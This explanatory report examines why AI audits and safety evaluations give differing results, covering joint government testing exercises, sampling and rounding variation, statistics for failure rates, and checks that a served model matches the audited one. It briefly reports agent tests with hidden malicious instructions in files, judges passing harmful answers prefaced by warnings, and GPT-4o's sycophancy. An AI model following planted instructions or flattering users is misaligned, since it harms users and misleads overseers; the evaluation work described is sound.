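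ACM's badges didn't help much. Half of the papers with its "reusable" badge failed the badge's requirements a year later. Angermeir and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers had been too lenient or the materials had stopped working. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a larger survey of 640 papers, also found that badges don't consistently guarantee that code will run as intended. Reporting is improving, though. Among the 177 papers covered by *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), the share that described the settings used to generate answers rose from 31.2% in 2023 to 57.8% in 2025.

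"None out of five" can't be used as a failure rate for audits, because a paid auditor might keep better files than an academic team with a conference deadline, or might keep good files and be forbidden to share them. But audits share these studies' dependence on a model that someone else controls. The code-translation paper named its model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version themselves. Nobody can now tell whether the drop from about 80% to at most 56% came from a different version or from something else in the experiment.

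### Government institutes testing together

The joint exercises removed most of these obstacles. The teams worked at the same time, mainly on openly available models, and could ask each other questions, but their results still differed.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, held its first exercise in October and November 2024. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

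The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. The gap came from how their software extracted the final answer and from how much text they let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If Singapore had been the only tester, it would probably have published the lower number, since 89.9% doesn't look like a mistake. (The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than either team's stated margin of error. The UK may have used different worked examples.)

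The teams deliberately tested the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US had the model reason before answering, spent extra time improving the prompt, and got 82.7.

The UK's figure describes how the model does with basic instructions and little help, while the American figure describes how it does when experts try hard, so this time there was no bug to fix. Either figure could be right for an audit, depending on its purpose. But a developer who wants to show that a model is bad at something dangerous has a reason to prefer the basic instructions, so the amount of effort should be set in the criteria before testing starts.

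### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise, which the network presented in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main strand. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, then rated each answer as acceptable or not. People from the participating institutes checked its ratings in the languages they knew.

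Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, using the same settings on slightly different computing setups. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), preliminary repeat runs in English, Japanese and Chinese gave consistent overall results. But the main findings include no figure for the agreement and rest on a single run in each language.

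The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. In a typical disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning.

Japan's annotators published a breakdown of 400 answers from one model, 81 of which they found unacceptable. The judge rejected only 41 of those 81, and it never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted. An auditor who relied on the judge would have reported that about 10% of answers were unacceptable, instead of about 20%. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, and if that influenced them, the true disagreement may be larger.

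Human judgements also varied, with French and English annotators sometimes grading similar answers differently because they disagreed about how much detail made instructions usable. Translation changed some of the questions, too. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds more innocent. One prompt about reproducing a copyrighted poem used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's team pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the request was legal in Canada.

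The UK led a separate cybersecurity strand with Mistral Large. This time the network agreed on prompts and a common testing tool beforehand, and reports that it reviewed the results faster than in November.

### What changed with agents

In its third exercise, published in July 2025, the network turned to agents that can use software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the exercise's two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The other two were the UK and Australia.

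To test for fraud and leaks, the teams gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two LLM judges scored everything the agents did, not only their final answers. One judge disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The tasks and models differ from February's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but judging agents looks harder. When an agent began a fraudulent task and then stopped to ask a question, human annotators failed it for having started, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

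Some tasks had no agreed right answer. For example, the annotators weren't sure whether an agent should send someone's medical details to a doctor without removing the name. A refusal also counted as a pass on a malicious task and as a failure on a harmless one. France's team concluded that the overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret, and that each kind of task needs its own pass rate.

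Agents could look safe because they lacked skill. On tasks where the user's request was harmless, including those where an attacker had hidden instructions in a file, the agents appeared safer in Farsi than in English. Canada's annotators suspected that the agents were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as the models' Farsi improves.

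The cybersecurity strand was closer to a controlled experiment. The teams ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each. They then varied one setting at a time:

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect overall; the agents mostly found workarounds |
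| Doubling the limit on how much text the agent could process | Almost no extra successes |
| Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words | Higher settings hurt one model and barely affected the other |
| The benchmark | The largest effect; both models did far worse on Cybench |

Korea's team varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, since small differences in setup didn't always change the result, but the pattern may not hold for other models. The report's summary of the cybersecurity findings swaps the names of the two models in its sentence on temperature, so a team that read only the summary would adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

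The same agent often got different results on the same puzzle. On Intercode, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others on 49% of the puzzles, and for the other model it was 57%. (How many attempts are enough is a statistical question for the next section.)

Some puzzles also turned out to be broken. A keyword search found signs of faults in the testing environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable agent might have worked around many of these faults. Still, an audit that attributed those failures to a lack of hacking ability would have understated the danger, and a second team using the same files would have repeated the error.

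Seah and colleagues recommend that testers check that every task is solvable, read the transcripts, and try out settings on a few tasks before the full run. They also recommend setting the limit on text high enough that raising it further brings no more successes. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (UK AISI, 2026). Its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers how to define an evaluation's objectives and select the tests.

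### Different failures, different remedies

| | Missing materials | Changed system | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok audits | Incomplete or vanished code; unclear instructions for the bots | New content and page code, more advertisements, perhaps a new algorithm | Topics, watch times and, above all, the metric |
| Studies using OpenAI's models | The main problem: 50 of 85 papers lacked usable code or data | Retired models in at least four of 18 cases | Guesses about model versions and settings |
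| Joint exercises | Little: teams shared code and logs | Little: teams tested the same models at about the same time | The main problem: scoring software, prompts, translations and judges |

Good records would have made many of the software-engineering papers reproducible, but other teams still couldn't have tested a retired model or TikTok as it was in 2021. The government institutes shared records and still disagreed, but they were able to use those records to find the cause of the GSM8K gap within weeks, whereas the reasons for the TikTok differences may never be known.

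None of this involved an independent team repeating a commissioned audit of a language model. There is very little direct evidence on repeated audits of these models, and even in the closest example, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a team repeated its own work. The team tested commercial models for bias using 36 names that suggest different genders and origins, then tested again about a year later. It found that the model offered as GPT-4.1 had changed under the same name.

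The team couldn't find out why, because its 2025 records don't show which model actually answered. It also formed its hypotheses after collecting both sets of data. Each comparison between origins used only three names, so removing one could reverse a small effect. Because the team repeated each model's test only once, it couldn't tell whether a shift in Claude's results within five weeks was a real change or ordinary variation between runs.

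## Why does the same test give different results, and how many runs are enough?

An unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question, so auditors need to know how much its answers normally vary before they can call a difference a real change.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the temperature is set to zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead.

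For *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers ran each test prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different random seeds and temperatures. A single run gave the same verdict as the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts. They recommend at least three runs per prompt, which raises the agreement to 95%. But a majority vote is an odd standard for safety, because a chatbot that helps with a fraud in five of 20 attempts would count as refusing, and a fraudster could get help by repeating the request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with uniformly strong scores on brief tests sometimes failed when researchers repeated identical prompts.

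Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose that on each question in a true/false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is somewhere between one third and 100%, spread evenly. It will get two thirds of its answers right on average. At temperature zero it always gives the answer it considers more probable, so it gets three quarters right. The score rises even though the model hasn't improved, and customers who use it at a normal temperature will still get the lower accuracy.

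Results also depend on how a prompt is worded. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic CHAOS* that models that look perfectly reliable on standard prompts have a substantial chance of failing when the same request is paraphrased or reordered. An agent's environment can vary too, because a website may time out or a file may be missing, as in the broken hacking puzzles that Seah and colleagues found. If a language model grades the answers, its grading adds some variation.

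### How rounding changes an answer

Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. This happens in four steps:

1. **The computer rounds.** Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, adds another 4 and still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. The total depends on the order of the additions.
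2. **Traffic and hardware change the order.** A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its graphics processors (GPUs) split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The numbers behind one customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The type and number of GPUs matter as well.
3. **A near-tie flips.** These errors are tiny and usually make no difference. But in an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, one run gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, while another run put "know" clearly ahead. The two runs therefore continued with different words.
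4. **The texts diverge.** The model chooses each token in light of all the earlier ones, so one changed word can alter everything after it. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the second step to batch size, which can change the order of addition. When it rewrote the model's routines to remove that effect, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical, which is good evidence for its explanation, at least on this setup. People often blame chance inside the processor instead, because many cores work at once and may finish in a different order each time. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, but when the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result each time. Auditors who run a model on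 their own hardware can control the batches, but auditors who query a public service can't, because the batches depend on other customers.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities by running prompts 50 times on four models and four types of processor. The probabilities shifted noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all when they were close to 0 or 1. So rounding will rarely change a one-word answer with a probability close to 1, but it has many chances to change a long answer in which the top tokens are often almost equally likely. Rounding also slightly changes the odds of sampling each token when the temperature is above zero. Fu and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how vulnerable a test is to these shifts. That would avoid many repeat runs, but it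 requires grey-box access.

### Twelve ways to run the same model

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four small open models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They tested each configuration in three number formats: BF16, a common 16-bit format; FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds less coarsely; and FP32, which uses 32 bits. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the models and two sets of maths problems.

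| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 (30 problems) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers and so meets more near-ties. Its figure of 9 points sounds alarming, but each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger test, the same model's scores varied by only about one point. The small test probably contributes as much to the headline figure as the rounding does. (The 9 points are also a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations would be larger.)

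Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators with enough computing power sample at a normal temperature, run the test many times, and report the average with error bars. For the DeepSeek model in BF16, increasing the number of AIME'24 runs from 16 to 64 reduced the standard deviation of its average score across hardware setups from 1.7 points to 0.4. For evaluators who can do only one run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32. Since FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, they also offer LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It is nearly as stable as full FP32 and uses 34% less memory.

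The evidence conflicts on which setups vary most. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. The difference might arise because Yuan and colleagues used two or four GPUs and Fu and colleagues used one. For now, auditors should record the batch size rather than guess at its effect.

### The price of identical answers

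Engineers can now make a model's answers repeatable, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab's method lengthened a test job from 26 seconds to 42. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, this approach slowed all 11 and cut the server's total output by 56%. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recalculates it in a fixed order and redoes anything that doesn't match. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check, and more than half of them needed no correction. Gond and colleagues mention auditing as one of the uses.

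Other estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15–324% more output than the approach that Thinking Machines Lab introduced, and *EigenAI* (2026), a developer's paper about its own system, puts the extra delay at about 1.8%. The tests used different models and workloads, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. An audit might involve a few thousand requests, and running them at even half speed would be tolerable.

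A "deterministic" setting may not give identical results every time. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups had no mismatches. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test, and one matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. These mismatches were in the model's raw scores and don't necessarily change the text. Their own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they verified its design mathematically. But the guarantee covers one fixed model and configuration, so another team with different processors could still get different text.

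Repeatable answers also don't show how often a system fails. An auditor who replays the same 500 answers will get the same count every time, even if the first count was lucky.

### Putting error bars on a failure rate

Auditors can use statistics to estimate how much luck affects a measured failure rate. If a system fails at a true rate p and the auditor tries n independent prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the measured rate will typically be from the true one. An auditor who doesn't know the true rate puts the measured one into the formula. A 95% confidence interval then runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of such intervals would contain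 the true value.

The bank's auditor found four harmful answers in 200, or 2%, and the limit was 5%. The formula gives an interval from 0.1% to 3.9%, which is below the limit. But it assumes that the possible results form a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are only four failures. An exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 0.5% to 5.0%, so the upper end is roughly at the limit.

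Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the bell-curve method usually greatly understates uncertainty in small tests, and they advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. When a test finds no failures, the method gives a margin of error of zero, even though the exact interval for no failures in 200 prompts extends to a failure rate of 1.8%.

Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

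### Two honest auditors and a 2% limit

Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot to give harmful answers to at most 2% of a certain kind of request. The chatbot's true rate is 3%, so the regulator should refuse it. An auditor tries 500 independent prompts once each and passes the chatbot if no more than ten answers are harmful.

Suppose a rule allows at most 2% of a chatbot's answers to be harmful, and the chatbot's true rate is 3%. An auditor who samples 500 answers should expect 15 harmful ones. The standard error is 0.76 percentage points, so the limit is only about 1.3 standard errors below the true rate. Even a careful auditor has an 11.5% chance, about one in nine, of seeing ten or fewer harmful answers and passing a chatbot that breaks the rule.

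Now suppose another auditor runs the same test with 500 new prompts. The probability that one auditor passes the chatbot and the other doesn't is 2 × 0.115 × 0.885, or 20%. The regulator would then receive contradictory reports even though neither auditor made a mistake.

Using 2,000 prompts each would nearly solve the problem by cutting the standard error to 0.38 points, the chance of a false pass to 0.4%, and the chance of disagreement to 0.7%.

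But few auditors write even 500 independent prompts, because it is easier to write 50 templates, such as a request for a fake invoice, and produce ten variants of each by changing the names and phrasing. A chatbot that complies with one variant will probably comply with others, so the auditor learns less from ten answers to one template than from ten answers to unrelated requests.

Statisticians describe the similarity within a group by a number, ρ, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m variants per template, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. With ten variants per template, the auditor's 500 prompts are equivalent to between 50 and 500 independent ones, depending on ρ.

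Auditors have to estimate ρ from data. For a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller reports correct standard errors 1.88 times as large as the simple formula gives, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. If the fraud templates had the same ρ, the 500 prompts would provide about as much information as 142 independent ones.

| What each auditor uses | Worth in independent prompts | False pass | Two auditors disagree |
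|---|---|---|---|
| 500 independent prompts | 500 | 11.5% | 20% |
| 2,000 independent prompts | 2,000 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 50 templates with 10 variants each | about 142 | about 29% | about 41% |

The last row assumes that the templates' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice, and that each auditor writes new templates. The borrowed ρ is only an illustration. In Miller's other examples, reading tests with several questions about each passage, the correct standard errors were 1.1 and 3.05 times the simple ones. If the two auditors shared 50 templates, they would agree more often, but partly because chance in the choice of templates would push both results in the same direction.

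Treating repeated runs of the same prompt as independent can make results look more certain than they are. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out with tools. It ran each setup three times, which gave about 252 results per model and condition, enough to reliably detect only differences of 10–13 points or more. Its main test treated the three runs as independent. When the researchers checked by keeping one run per setup, three of their 16 significant comparisons were no longer reliably significant.

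### More prompts or more runs?

With a fixed budget, an auditor can add questions or repeat the existing ones. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each question. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts the variance by half and requires only as many answers as asking each original question twice.

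Adding new prompts is better than repeating existing ones if new prompts are easy to write. Repeating prompts makes more sense when they are scarce, as with biosecurity questions that only a few experts can write.

The choice also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs are enough for a claim about the fixed set, but a claim about the population needs a wider interval because another set of questions might have been harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the population. An audit nearly always needs to make a claim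 about the population, because customers will use prompts that aren't among the auditor's 500.

Repetition is much more valuable when auditors compare two systems on the same prompts, for instance to see whether an update has made a chatbot less safe. A hard prompt is usually hard for both versions, so much of the difference between prompts cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that most of the remaining noise typically comes from the models' own inconsistency, which averaging repeated runs reduces. If an evaluator compares only the overall scores of two models on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the difference has to be about 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many runs can lower that threshold to 2–4 points.

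### Deciding before the test

The parties should agree on the sample size and the pass mark before testing starts, because an auditor who chooses either one after seeing the results can get almost any verdict.

Passing a chatbot when "the measured rate of harmful answers is at most 2%" is a much weaker criterion than requiring that "we are 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%". With 500 independent prompts, the confidence rule allows only four harmful answers. A chatbot with a true rate of 3% would then pass less than one time in 1,000, but a good chatbot with a true rate of 1% would fail 56% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the same rule allows 29 harmful answers and the good chatbot passes 98% of the time, so a strict rule needs a large sample to be fair. Nobody can show a rate below 2% with 95% confidence using fewer than 149 independent prompts, even if none of them produces a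 harmful answer.

The number of test items needed depends on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a standard formula for the sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, an evaluator needs about 185 independent items, and for a rise from 5% to 8%, 477. By the same formula, distinguishing a chatbot's 3% rate from a 2% limit takes about 1,750. With templates like those above, the auditor would need 3.5 times as many, or more than 6,000.

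The more criteria an audit checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. An auditor who checks 18 criteria at the usual 5% level has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent and nothing is wrong. *Mind the GAP* corrects for this by dividing the 5% level by 18, the number of comparisons it planned.

**When to stop.** If auditors can keep adding prompts until the rate drops below the limit, a borderline system has many chances to pass. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how groups of AI agents hand work to one another, is a good model for preventing this. Its researchers registered their sample sizes in advance and promised not to add samples after seeing results. They also ran a pilot on separate tasks that could stop the study, for example if more than 10% of the final answers were in the wrong format. The pilot didn't estimate the effect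 they were looking for, so they had no early estimate that might tempt them to change the plan.

The parties should also agree before testing on what happens if the confidence interval includes the limit. One acceptable rule is to call the result undecided and test again with 2,000 new prompts.

### Variation as a finding

Joshi and colleagues think evaluators are wrong to treat variation between runs as a nuisance. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single repeatable answer doesn't show the others. They report that tests with one deterministic run per prompt systematically underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous answers. They conclude that "deterministic inference kills", and they want evaluators to aim for stable frequencies of outcomes instead of identical text.

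They are right about testing once at temperature zero, but this is a weak argument against repeatable arithmetic. Qin and colleagues call an engine deterministic if the same prompt and random seed give the same answer. With such an engine, an auditor could run each prompt with 20 different seeds, report how often the chatbot failed, and let another team with the same setup replay all 20 answers. This would remove the variation caused by rounding errors while preserving the model's real unpredictability.

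Some differences between runs are not worth reporting. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) points out that two coding agents can write different programs that both meet the requirements. It recommends deciding in advance which properties of the result matter and letting everything else vary. For the fraud test, the property that matters is whether the chatbot gave usable help, so the wording of a refusal can vary.

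An average score can hide differences that matter. NIST's announcement of its publication, *New Report* (2026), describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one set, which asks about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. In the other, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, scores varied less from question to question, but the models were less consistent on each one. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to another NIST document, makes a similar case for agents. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and recommends that evaluators measure reliability as well as accuracy.

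The same distinction matters for the chatbot that gives harmful answers 3% of the time. It might always give harmful answers to 3% of the prompts and never to the others, in which case the developer could look for what those prompts have in common and fix the problem. Or it might have a 3% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, in which case a fraudster who sends the same request 30 times has a 60% chance of getting help. An auditor who runs each prompt only once can't tell which is true, and a report that gives only the rate would describe both chatbots identically.

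## How can anyone tell that the system in use is the one that was audited?

An audit result describes the system as it was during the test, however many runs the auditor does. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the GPT-4o model had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

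### What a model name leaves open

A model name only directs a request to a service. The provider can change the service's weights, system prompts, search tools, misuse filters, settings, software or hardware without changing the name. Two customers may even get different configurations at the same time, because providers test updates on some users first and adapt their products to different countries.

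Makers of conventional software solved this problem with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different code. An auditor can publish the hash of the software they audited, and anyone else can use it to check whether they have the same file.

Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property *referential stability*. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that somebody reaches by using identifier i in circumstances c, such as a particular date, country or account type. The identifier is stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A claim about a system is *bound* if its identifier is stable over all the circumstances in which people will rely on the claim, and *unbound* otherwise.

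Suppose the bank's auditor tested the chatbot in March and certified it until December, and the bank rewrote the system prompt in May. The auditor's figure of 2% is still true of the March chatbot. But the claim is unbound, because customers who use the chatbot under that name no longer get the system the auditor tested. If the auditor had certified the chatbot for March only, the claim would have been bound, though not very useful.

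When claims about a system aren't tied to a specific version, it is also hard to check whether a problem has been fixed. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in several jurisdictions took action, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

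### 223 labels for one model name

OpenAI offers a partial remedy: one of its interfaces returns a code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. OpenAI describes the code as identifying the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether auditors could use it as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes, divided equally among six model names. They always sent the same prompt from a single account, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

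Answers from "gpt-4.1" carried 223 different codes, and the most common one appeared on only 7.2% of them. Model names that include a date were little more consistent, although researchers and auditors widely treat them as fixed versions. The most consistent of these was "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", with 37 codes, the most common of which appeared on 18.8% of answers.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code can't serve as a stable reference, which seems right, because an auditor who writes down today's code has no way to request that configuration again. They also conclude that the configurations themselves keep changing under fixed names, but it is less clear how much this should worry an auditor. A new code shows that OpenAI has put a different label on the system that produced the answer. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and it might change whenever a request goes to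 another group of machines running the same weights. Ristea and Mavroudis define an identifier as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. Counting codes can't establish that, and they didn't test whether the model behaved differently under different codes.

Some evidence suggests that the model may not have changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 19 of OpenAI's endpoints (the addresses through which programs query a model) and detected no changes. One of them was "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which they followed from June to December 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for the same endpoint in spring 2026. The two studies cover different months, and Chauvin and colleagues deliberately ignored small shifts, so the contrast is only suggestive. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and has left it out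 of its newer interface.

### Comparing the answers

An auditor who can't rely on labels can compare what the systems write. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the audited model, and to the live service. If the two are the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as closely as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test measures any shortfall with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

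MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference P, q and q′ are two answers from the service Q, and E stands for the average. The function k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a k that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at 20 on average, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 15, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. To test whether chance could explain a value of 10, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two piles, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. If the shuffled piles rarely give a value as high as 10, the two sources probably differ.

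In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which is rounding a model's weights to fewer bits so that it costs less to run. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would.

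Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Commercial services often return plain text instead of tokens, so Gao and colleagues had to compare the answers character by character, which makes the test less sensitive. In simulated character-level comparisons, the test detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may therefore have been running compressed models too.

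A service can also fail an audit test for a trivial reason. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a service that failed the MMD test every time because its software dropped the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the service failed only 21% of the time.

Their own test is less sensitive to such details and harder for a provider to recognise:

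1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and sends each prompt 100 times to a trusted copy of the model.
2. For every token in every answer, the auditor looks up its position in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens. The average of the logarithms of these positions is the answer's score, which is higher for answers that would be unusual for the trusted copy.
3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates r, the share of the copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
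4. If the models are the same, the 100 values of r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor measures the departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]², where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every rate of model substitution, from never to always. The test caught 4-bit versions of three models 39–64% of the time. But it caught 8-bit versions of two of them, Gemma and Mistral, only about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate.

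### Watching an endpoint all year

Those tests suit an occasional check. Because a provider can change its system on any day, continuous monitoring needs something much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next because of rounding, so the researchers average them over a batch of requests and compare two batches:

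S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two batches, and n is the number of tokens. A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model alter all its weights, which changes its response to almost any prompt. The method could often detect a single step of further training.

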